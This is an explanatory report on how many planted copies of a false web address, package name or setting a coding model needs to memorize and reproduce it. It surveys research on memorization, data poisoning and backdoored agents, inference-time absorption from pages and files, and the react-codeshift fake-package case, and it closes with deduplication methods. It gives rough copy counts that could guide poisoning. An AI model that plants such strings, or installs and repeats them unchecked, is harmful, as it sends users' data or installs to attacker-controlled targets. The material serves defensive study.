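# How few planted examples a coding assistant needs to absorb a false endpoint, dependency or setting

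## What a planted fact is and how it reaches a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that writes and changes software at a person's request. The model learned to do this largely from public material such as code repositories, documentation, forum answers and other web pages. Anyone can add a string to that material, such as the address of a web service or the name of a software package, and it can later turn up in code that the assistant writes for somebody else. If the string is false, the code may send data to the wrong machine or install the wrong software. The number of copies needed for this to happen has to be found by experiment.

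### Training, and the tools that come out of it

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a web address breaks into many. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. This reduces the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 6.9. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so a false address changes the weights in the same way as a correct one.

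Developers typically train a model in stages, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of raw, low-quality internet text. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token prediction but uses a small, carefully made set of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates answers and training favours the ones that score well. Outsiders can most easily add text to the pretraining data. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that it often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could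 infiltrate.

This training produces three kinds of tool. A completion tool proposes the next few lines while a programmer types. A chat assistant answers questions and writes longer passages, which the programmer copies or accepts. An agent carries out a task by opening and editing files, running commands, and using the output to choose its next step. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives three criteria for identifying agents that work through a command line: running commands must be the main means of progress, the results must shape later actions, and removing the command line must materially change the work. Such agents routinely install dependencies and edit configuration.

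A product's name no longer shows whether it is a completion tool or an agent. GitHub Copilot became known for completion and now also has an agent mode with terminal access, as *Agentic Education* (2026) observes. The difference matters for planted facts because it affects how many people look at a string before it takes effect. In a completion tool, the programmer sees the address in the line being written. An agent working alone may install a package before anyone has read its name. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students solve programming tasks with both a copilot and an agent. They attributed much of the effort the agent saved to its debugging and setting up complex environments by itself. Setting up an environment largely means getting package names and settings right, so the agent takes over some of the checking as well as the work.

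### Strings that nobody can work out

A planted fact is a specific string that someone has placed in public material and that a model is liable to repeat as if it were correct. It is usually a false endpoint, dependency or configuration value. For example, a weather service's programs might send their requests to the endpoint `api.weather.example` (internet standards reserve the ending `.example` for illustrations, so the address leads nowhere). A tutorial that gives the address as `data.weather.example` contains a false endpoint. The service might also publish a dependency, a package called `example-weather-client` for programmers to install, and a forum answer that recommends `example-weather-connector` names the wrong one. If the service's documentation sets `station_timeout = 30` and a copied settings file has `3000`, the second value can spread through other people's projects just as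 an address can.

These strings are all arbitrary. Nothing about weather or programming determines that the address begins with `api` and not `data`. A sorting routine is different, since a capable model can work it out and test the result. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, draw the same distinction between arbitrary facts, whose truth cannot be determined from the training data, and systematic ones such as arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Endpoints and package names are somewhat more predictable than birthdays because they follow naming conventions, but this makes matters worse in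 one respect, since a wrong guess looks exactly like a right answer.

The strings must also be exact, because one wrong token in an address gives a different machine or none at all. If an address has twelve tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of producing the whole address is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. An essay written with the same accuracy would still read as fluent, since most near misses in prose are harmless.

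Better reasoning therefore helps less than one might expect. The correct string must have been in the model's training data, or the model must look it up. The model can test a candidate by sending a request, but a reply shows only that a server is running at that address. Sometimes there is no correct string to learn. In *Scam2Prompt*, which starts from a cryptocurrency theft in November 2024, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) note that the trading platform involved had no official programming interface, so the only ones on offer came from third parties, including scams. A false endpoint then has no true one to compete with in the training data.

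### Through the weights, or through the page

Absorption means that a model answers an ordinary request with a planted fact. The fact may have entered the model's weights during training, or it may be in text the model receives while it works, such as a file in the repository, a web page returned by a search tool, or a package's installation notes. The NIST taxonomy similarly separates attacks at training time from attacks at inference time, when the finished model is in use.

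The two routes differ in how soon they work, how many copies they need and how long the effect lasts. A model absorbs a planted fact into its weights only when a developer collects the data and trains on it, and the fact generally has to be repeated. Removing the original page afterwards does not undo this. As Chen and colleagues remark, a search engine can delist a harmful address, but the trained weights stay as they are. A model that takes the fact from a page in its input can absorb it within minutes of publication and from a single copy, and the effect ends when the page is gone from the input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of this second route to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An agent can treat a line in a manual about installing a package as a command, whereas a human reader would decide what to do about it.

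The size of this second opening depends on the kind of tool. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) treats as central the difference between completion tools, whose context the editor selects beforehand, and agents, which search the code base for their own context. Agents therefore read more text that nobody chose for them.

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this on code. They recorded the solutions that three Llama 3 models wrote to Python problems, then repeated each request with an added statement that a function or operator in the solution was deprecated, or that another function had replaced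 it. All three models mostly kept using the old function or operator. The models were small by 2026 standards, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the two larger ones followed the prompt more often than the smallest, so the result may not carry over to the models inside current agents. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that correct documentation in the input will always override a false string learned in training.

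To identify which route a planted fact took, a study has to rule out one of them. The Scam2Prompt audit considers only code that comes directly from the model, without input from a search engine or other outside tool, which suggests that the addresses it finds came from the model's weights.

### Hard cases

Models also produce false strings that nobody planted. When the string is the name of a software package, researchers call this package hallucination. A planted string differs from an invented one in that it was in the training data or the input before the model produced it. The package name react-codeshift has been both. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, when no such package had ever existed and 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. Aikido, the security company where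 Eriksen works, traces the name to a single commit of 47 machine-written instruction files for agents, and explains it as a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The model that wrote those files invented the name, but an agent that later takes it from one of the 237 repositories is repeating a planted fact. The classification therefore depends on the particular model and on dates, especially whether the string was already public when that model was trained or consulted.

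A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, whereas an unconditional planted fact needs no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives an example of the unconditional kind, though it plants a preference rather than a string. Planted discussions made up 0.1% of a 65-million-parameter model's training tokens and raised the rate at which the model preferred the favoured name from 55.3% to 73.9%.

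A false weather address appears only when somebody asks about weather, but that request is what makes an address relevant, whereas a backdoor's trigger has no legitimate bearing on the output it causes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch into command-line agents and used, as one of their triggers, a kind of ordinary text that a victim's own request can contain. The NIST glossary requires a trigger to be rare in normal operation, and this one is rare across all users but may be common at the targeted organisation. It is still a backdoor, because nothing about the cue calls for the planted command, and on comparison prompts without the cue the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, while anyone who asks the right everyday question and checks the answer will find a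 false endpoint that has no trigger.

An attacker may plant a string in training data for gain. Researchers plant canaries, artificial strings that occur nowhere else, and look for them in a model's output to measure what it retains. (Benchmark authors also use "canary" for a marker that lets developers filter test questions out of their training data.) Other strings get in by accident, like "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that the ADM+S Centre calls a digital fossil in AI systems. The term is hard to remove because a filter for it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

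Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist, falls between these. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers began circulating it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints to see whether AI systems would take it up, and chatbots went on to present it as real. Although it was planted for research, the material resembled an attacker's more than a canary, which is a random string that no reader would believe. The purpose of a planted string matters for blame and for what one does about the string afterwards, but it does not affect the training loss. We can therefore learn something about a harmful string from an experiment with a harmless one, provided that the two are alike in form and in how they occur in the data.

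### Count and share

Researchers measure the amount of planted material in two ways. The poison count is the number of planted examples in a training set, and the poison share is that number as a fraction of the whole set. If 40 pages with the false weather address end up in a training corpus, and the developer then trains larger models on larger corpora that contain the same 40 pages and no new planted ones, the poison count stays at 40 while the poison share falls.

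| Documents in the corpus | Poison count | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 0.004% |
| 10 million | 40 | 0.0004% |
| 1 billion | 40 | 0.000004% |

The number of planted pages stays fixed while their share of the corpus falls a thousandfold. If the share had stayed at 0.004%, the largest corpus would contain 40,000 planted pages. Whether adding training data dilutes a planted fact enough to make it harmless depends on whether absorption is determined by the number of planted pages or by their share.

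Differences in counting can make studies hard to compare. Researchers may compute the planted share over documents or over tokens, and if planted pages are four times as long as the average page, their share of tokens will be about four times their share of documents. The poison count also differs from the repetition count, which is the number of times the string itself occurs. If 40 planted pages each print the address three times, the poison count is 40 and the repetition count is 120.

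Small percentages can mislead, both about whether planted text is enough to work and about how much of it there is. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. Those documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest corpus. Hu and colleagues planted up to 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, which also sounds like very little but is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much planted text.

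## How many repetitions a model needs to memorize a rare string

The number of repetitions a model needs to memorize a rare string depends a good deal on how researchers test for memorization. After training on 40 pages that contain a false address for a weather API, a model may give that address to anyone who asks, or it may only assign it a slightly higher probability than other invented addresses. Researchers have tests for both outcomes.

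### Measuring what a model retains

One test compares losses, because text a model saw in training usually has a lower loss than similar text it did not see. A drop in loss shows that the string affected the weights, but this can happen well before the model absorbs the string. Suppose the model gave `data.weather.example` a probability of one in a million before it trained on the 40 pages, and one in a thousand afterwards. The loss of the whole string has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9, but a programmer who asks for the address will still hardly ever receive it.

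A stricter test is whether the model can reproduce the string exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it somewhere in the training data. The model must do this under greedy decoding, where it picks the most probable token at every step. In the experiments, the string was always 50 tokens long, about 127 characters on average, and a single wrong token counted as a failure.

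Exposure is a measure for canaries, whose possible values a researcher can list. A canary might be a sentence that ends in a random four-digit code. There are 10,000 such codes, so the researcher has the model score every one of them in the same sentence and ranks them by probability. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1) = 13.29 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 13.29 − 12.29 = 1 bit. Each further bit halves the rank, so a code with 4 bits of exposure ranks 625th. A code that was not in the training data is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half, so its median exposure is about 1 bit, and values near 1 indicate no measurable memorization.

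Exposure can rise long before a model outputs the code. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that a model may not output even the top-ranked code, because the ranking covers only the listed candidates and greedy decoding may produce other text.

The measure comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), in which Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted canaries, random strings in a fixed format, into training data, trained models on it and computed each canary's exposure. They made the strings random because a model doesn't need to know a random string to learn its task, so any memory of one is unintended. They tested research datasets and also Smart Compose, a Google product trained on billions of sequences.

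### The log-linear curve

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues studied memorization of ordinary text rather than artificial strings. They used the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, whose 825-gigabyte training set was public. They drew 1,000 sequences from that set for each of many bands of repetition, from 2 copies to about 900, and measured the fraction a model could finish verbatim. This fraction rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the repetition count added roughly the same number of percentage points. The models did reproduce strings that occurred only a few times, but rarely.

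Larger models and longer prompts also increased the share of sequences reproduced. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test set. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Some memorized strings therefore appear only when the prompt closely resembles the original text. Carlini and colleagues cite a report of the same pattern in GitHub Copilot, which emitted memorized code mostly after long prompts very similar to its training data.

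Better guessing explains only a small part of why larger models complete more sequences. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

However, the study only observes finished models, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability. Much of the text that occurs 500 times on the web is boilerplate, which may be easy to predict as well as frequent.

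### Copies assigned at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) set the repetition counts themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each model had two versions, one trained only on the web text and one trained on the same text with added passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and questions from well-known benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each added text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some smaller datasets used fewer levels), so a difference in memorization between 4 copies and 16 must come from the number of copies. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the added texts. The additions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

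The biographies are the closest thing in *Hubble* to planted facts. Each follows a template and has nine details, including a birthday, a university, an email address and a long random identifier. The researchers gave the model part of a biography and tested it on a missing detail. When the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly 100% of the time after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt included only the person's name. It also varied with the type of detail, so a model could get one fact from a biography right and another wrong, even though both had appeared equally often in training.

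Wei and colleagues also found that different tests detect memorization at different numbers of copies. For the Wikipedia passages, the same model had a significantly lower loss after 4 copies, but a test of verbatim reproduction showed nothing until 16. The next table shows how the loss signal grows in the 8-billion-parameter model they trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a text the model saw has a lower loss than one it did not see, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect separation.

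| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy usually had almost no visible effect, but on three of the benchmarks, one copy of a question with its answer raised the accuracy of models trained on the smaller corpus. Memory of a question could also depend on its form. In the WinoGrande benchmark, the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two words. When the researchers inserted its questions in multiple-choice form and tested the model on the plain sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. By analogy, a model that has seen a false timeout only in settings files may not reproduce it when somebody asks for a function call that sets the same value.

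When the texts appear during training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain them. Copies saved during training show that it had memorized them and then lost them because it had no further exposure. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model retained more than one exposed to them throughout.

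### Why larger models keep rarer things

At every repetition count, the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter one, and its memorization became measurable after fewer copies. Both models memorized less when the same copies were in the larger corpus. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found a related pattern for facts that occur naturally in the training text. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia and estimated how often each fact occurred there by counting the sentences that mention both its parts, such as a country and its capital. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Among facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, the larger of two Llama models answered 32.7% correctly and the smaller one 29.1%. On more frequent facts, the smaller model was slightly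 ahead, with 88.7% against 85.4%.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They begin with a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for only N features. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the largest product of strength (how much the feature lowers the loss on its own task) and frequency (that task's share of the data). A feature of strength 1 in a task that makes up 0.25% of the data has a product of 0.0025. A feature of strength 0.01 in a task that makes up half the data has a product of 0.005, so the network keeps it first. A small network therefore uses its room for minor refinements of common tasks before it keeps anything about a rare one.

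Huang and colleagues then showed how networks lose rare material during training. In one experiment, a rare task was absent for 1,280 training steps, appeared in a single batch, and was absent again. Small networks learned something from each appearance, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next one. Large networks had learned the common tasks so well that these updates were weak, so what they learned from the rare task accumulated. The team also pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

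The result does not transfer directly, because a web address is a simple string rather than a task. But it is consistent with the forgetting in *Hubble*, and it gives a reason to expect that models much larger than 8 billion parameters will retain a string after seeing fewer copies, other things being equal.

### Rare facts and the precision of the arithmetic

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured recall at finer steps. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with six details, and varied how often each person appeared in training, doubling from 1 to 256 times. They counted a detail as recalled if the model gave its correct first token after a sentence opening used in training. In their most realistic setting, the biographies were scattered through web text and the model had about 40 million parameters. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer,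 and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. This agrees well with the 16 copies in *Hubble*, though the agreement may be partly luck, since the model was about 200 times smaller than the largest *Hubble* model and its corpus had only 1 billion tokens.

Their main interest was numerical precision. Most training arithmetic used to be done in 16 bits, but 4-bit methods now reach nearly the same loss, and Nvidia has trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way. Lu and Zhang emulated Nvidia's 4-bit format. To reach the same recall as the 16-bit model, the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures with biographies alone and 1.52 times as many with biographies in web text. A fact that takes 40 exposures in the 16-bit web-text run would take about 61 in the 4-bit run. Some of this gap arises because the finished model also computes its answers in 4 bits. When both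 models answered in 16 bits, the factors were 1.26 and 1.30.

The overall loss of the two models differed by only 0.5% and 2%, so a developer watching the loss would hardly notice that rare facts had become harder to learn. In the runs with biographies alone, the difference was small because half of the details in the validation text belong to people who appeared 256 times in training, and both models had learned those details well.

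Rounding to 4 bits adds error to the gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes each weight. The usual training algorithm, Adam, divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Error inflates the estimate, so the changes shrink and each exposure has less effect. In Lu and Zhang's simplified model, if the error adds r times the gradient's own mean square at every weight, the number of exposures needed grows by a factor of √(1 + r), or 1.41 when r = 1. Smaller changes can't be the whole explanation, because extra exposures were still needed when Lu and Zhang raised the learning rate to compensate. In a test with added random noise at twice the size of the 4-bit error, about two thirds of the increase in exposures needed came from noise in the changes themselves.

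### When the answer is already in the input

Repetition sometimes has almost no effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. The roughly 10,000 training examples included canaries for 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference code that the model had to repeat in its answer. In some runs the customer's message contained the code, and in others it said only that the code had been redacted. The test after training always hid the code.

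When the message contained the code during training, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, which is no better than chance. Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits by 16 appearances when the code was redacted. The models had produced the right code in both cases, but they only needed to copy it when it was in the message. When the model from the visible-code runs was given a message with a new code, it copied the new one every time. Copying predicts the digits almost perfectly, so the loss on them is close to zero and training has little left to change.

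Some messages disguised the code, replacing each digit with a fruit name by a rule that also depended on the previous digit. Exposure then generally fell between the other two conditions. The contrast between those two conditions also held for a different model that read its codes from screenshots. Its median exposure was 1.39 bits after 128 appearances with visible codes, but reached its maximum after four with redacted ones.

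When a page prints a false address three times, the model can copy the second and third occurrences from the first. The 120 occurrences on 40 such pages may therefore have little more effect than one occurrence on each of 40 pages. If so, the number of separate pages predicts absorption better than the number of times the string occurs. This is an extrapolation from the canary study, which covers only fine-tuning, where the loss is computed on the answer alone, while pretraining computes it on every token of a page.

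Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the number of appearances fixed and changed what else was in the training set. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary in the run appeared four times. Their median rose to 13.29 bits, the maximum possible, when the run also contained canaries that appeared more often. Perhaps the model learns from the frequent canaries to connect a customer's name with a code, which makes each code easier to learn.

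Their results on timing complicate those of *Hubble*. With a constant learning rate, strings that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 bits when they appeared in the first fifth of training, 8.74 in the middle fifth and 13.29 in the last fifth. But developers often lower the learning rate towards zero as training proceeds, and with such a schedule the medians were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. The model has less time to forget a late string, but if the learning rate is nearly zero by then, the string changes the weights very little.

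### What code models memorize most

Nobody has published a code version of *Hubble*, in which addresses and package names appear a known number of times in the training data. Existing studies look for training text in the output of finished code models. For *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen took random 150-token stretches from Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub. They kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens a 2-billion-parameter model could produce from the first 100. They sorted these by content and gave various models a harder test, with only the middle 50 tokens as the prompt. The largest model, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the stretches.

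| Content of the stretch | Number in the test | Reproduced by the 350-million-parameter model | Reproduced by the 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data | 135 | 51 (38%) | 93 (69%) |
| Licence text | 13 | 2 (15%) | 7 (54%) |
| Documentation | 86 | 3 (3%) | 38 (44%) |
| Program logic | 679 | 43 (6%) | 296 (44%) |
| Tests | 87 | 2 (2%) | 37 (43%) |

The percentages are useful for comparing rows, but they don't measure how much of all public code these models can recite, because the stretches came from duplicated files and had already passed one extraction test. Python programs often keep their settings and addresses in dictionaries, which are lists of names with values. The smallest model reproduced 38% of the dictionaries but only 6% of the program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that dictionaries are hard to generalise about because they are dense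 with information, so the model relies on memorization instead. Some of the memorized samples contained API keys, the secret strings that identify a program to a web service, although the sample the researchers investigated was also easy to find with a search engine.

Later studies found the same top two categories but differ on their order. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that the StarCoder2 models memorized this kind of data and licence text most often. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that every model it tested memorized licences most often, by a wide margin, though licences made up just 0.7% of its benchmark. The models also memorized some unique snippets.

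Models probably memorize licences and tables of settings for different reasons. Licences are long, but thousands of files begin with the same one, so repetition alone would explain why models know them. A table of settings may be much rarer, but the model can't work out its values from the rest of the file. A false endpoint isn't repeated as often as a licence, at least at first, but it is as arbitrary as the values in a settings table.

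Further training can make a model less likely to reproduce such material. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 reproduced 75.61% of the data samples in the test before fine-tuning and 18.90% afterwards. Even so, fine-tuning affected data less than any other category.

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of extracting memorized code. In the simplest, they had CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write 20,000 pieces of code from only the marker that begins a file. They found 40,125 different passages of at least six lines that also appeared word for word in its training data. In a sample of 381, licence and copyright text occurred in 216, import statements in 129 and configuration in 38. Import statements name a program's dependencies, so package names are among the things this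 model repeated most. The model wrote a passage more often the more often it occurred in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.804 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The six-line rule keeps trivial matches such as `a = 1` out of the count, but it also excludes a lone address or package name, which takes up only one line. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for some strings, using a tool that recognises secrets. The 20,000 outputs contained 25 IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet), 25 keys and 914 email addresses that matched the training data exactly. They also found that the newer StarCoder had output cryptocurrency addresses that appear in code on GitHub. A model can evidently memorize long strings of arbitrary characters, but these searches did not measure how many copies it needed.

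All of these models are old or small by present standards. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tested current agents on 186 tasks, in each of which the agent builds a whole program from a specification and a public repository serves as the reference. It split the agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and computed the share that also occurs in the reference. With Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 of the tasks, and more than three quarters on 8 to 13. None of the eight other models passed one half on any task. Some overlap is bound to occur because programmers write similar things in similar ways, but that would apply to all the models alike. The agents received a specification rather than the opening lines of a file, so they can evidently reproduce long stretches of repository code during ordinary work. The developers don't publish their training data,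 so we can't tell how often each repository appeared in it.

### Memory of what code does

Each of these methods compares text with text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues asked in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) whether a model can retain what a function does without retaining its wording. They took substantive functions, such as ones with hard-coded business rules, from the training data of four open models. They gave each model the code before the function and the line that names it, and the model wrote the rest of the function. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs and compared the results.

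They count a function as functionally memorized if the model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the wording of the two overlaps little, and a reference model fails to match the original's behaviour. The reference is an earlier version of the same model, from before this part of the training. It is needed to tell memory from competence, since a good model will write a correct sorting function even if it has never seen that particular one.

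Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one, the original contained fixed values for certain cities. The model with 32 billion parameters wrote a function with a quite different structure that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's function matched on none. For this model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test had flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the counts for functional memorization may be somewhat too high, because the later training could also have made the model better at programming in general.

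For planted facts, the result matters mainly when the fact is a setting, because a model can write the same number in different ways. If the false timeout is 3000 and the model writes a function that sets the timeout to `50 * 60`, the model has absorbed the false value completely, but a search for "3000" will not find it. A false address has to be exact to work, so a search for the string will find it however the model arranges the surrounding code, unless the code assembles the address from pieces.

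The study also suggests that counting only exact copies underestimates repetition in code. For Python functions that the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced in behaviour but not in wording, the training data contained an average of 83 examples with similar meaning but different wording. For functions it reproduced in neither way, the average was 14. A configuration habit that spreads through many projects, each with its own variable names, may therefore be effectively repeated dozens of times in the training data even if each exact version appears only once.

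### Why there is no single number

The counts in these experiments are not exact thresholds, because they depend on which counts the researchers chose to test. *Hubble* includes texts with 4 copies and texts with 16 but none in between, so an effect first seen at 16 copies could start anywhere from 5 to 16. Memorization rises gradually with the number of copies, and at every count the model reproduces some strings and not others. The average is the wrong measure for a planted address, since a single memorized string is enough to do harm.

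The number of copies needed also depends on the kind of tool. A completion tool uses the surrounding file as its prompt. If that file resembles the page that contained the planted string, the situation is close to the one in *Hubble* where 16 copies gave nearly perfect recall. A user who asks a chat assistant for the address of a weather service supplies little more than a name, as in the condition where recall was much poorer. The same model could therefore produce the false string in an editor but not in a chat window.

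The circumstances that affect memorization also interact, so a base figure can't be corrected for each one separately. Seeing a string later in training strengthens memorization when the learning rate is constant but weakens it when the rate falls to zero. Four appearances gave either a weak signal or the strongest possible one, depending on the other canaries in the run. A repetition count is therefore informative only together with the model, training schedule, surrounding data and prompt that produced it.

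The experiments with known repetition counts used English text or short codes, in models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the studies of real repository code could not control how often each string occurred. When conditions favoured memorization, a few copies had a measurable effect, and roughly ten to a hundred made recall common. I would not treat these counts as a safe lower limit for a much larger coding model, because bigger models retained rarer material in every comparison of sizes and even single copies sometimes had an effect.

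## What deduplication and filtering remove from training data

The experiments with known repetition counts counted the copies a model trained on. The public web may hold many more, because developers clean their data before training. Deduplication removes repeated text, and filters remove pages that look like spam, gibberish or the wrong language. If 40 repositories contain the false address of the weather service, a model may train on all 40, 20 or only one, depending on how alike they are and how the developer cleans the data.

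### Three ways to find repeated text

Exact deduplication computes a hash of each whole file, a short code derived from its contents, and discards any file whose hash matches an earlier one. The method is fast, but changing a single character gives a file a different hash. Some pipelines therefore standardise the text first. The pipeline for *Code2Doc* (2025), a code documentation dataset, strips comments and extra spaces from each function before comparing it with others.

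Substring deduplication looks for passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for passages of at least 50 tokens that two documents shared word for word, and deleted each passage from one of the two. To find these passages, they joined all the documents into one long text and sorted its suffixes, which are the stretches that run from each position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", for instance, sort into "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The letters "ana" occur twice in the word, and sorting puts the two suffixes that begin with them next to each other. Repeated passages in a large corpus end up adjacent in the same way, so a program can find them all in one pass through the sorted list.

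Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents but allows small differences. It needs a measure of how similar two documents are and a way to avoid comparing billions of files pair by pair.

### Overlap between two licence headers

Suppose that two files begin with these headers:

```
Copyright 2021 Example Weather. Use of this file is subject to the terms in the licence.
Copyright 2024 Example Weather. Use of this file is subject to the terms in the licence.
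```

Each header has 16 words and therefore 14 sequences of three consecutive words, from "Copyright 2021 Example" to "in the licence". Two of these sequences include the year, and the other 12 are the same in both headers. Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Here the two together have 12 shared sequences plus two from each header, or 16, so the similarity is 12/16 = 0.75. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0. (Code pipelines usually work with sequences of five tokens.)

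MinHash estimates this figure without comparing the full lists. A hash function gives each sequence a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each header. Each of the 16 different sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two headers' minima match if that sequence is one of the 12 they share and differ otherwise, so the chance of a match is 12/16, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 256 different hash functions, about 192 of the minima should match, give or take seven. The program can estimate the similarity of two files from 256 numbers each, however long the files are.

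Comparing even these short signatures pair by pair would take too long. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) computes 112 minima for each document, divides them into 14 bands of eight, and compares only documents that match on all eight minima in at least one band. It links each compared pair whose estimated similarity is high enough, groups the documents connected by links, and keeps one from each group. Since a group can be a chain of links, the documents at its ends may be less alike than any linked pair.

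The comparison covers the whole document, so two files that share a licence header but contain different programs have low overall similarity. Both stay in the data, headers included. The same licence can therefore remain in thousands of files, which helps to explain why code models memorize licences so well.

### Memorized output before and after cleaning

Lee and colleagues tested deduplication on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original collection, one on a version with near-duplicate pages removed, and one on a version with repeated substrings removed. Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a run of 50 tokens that appeared exactly in the training data.

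| Training data | Copied output after one pass through the data | Copied output after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

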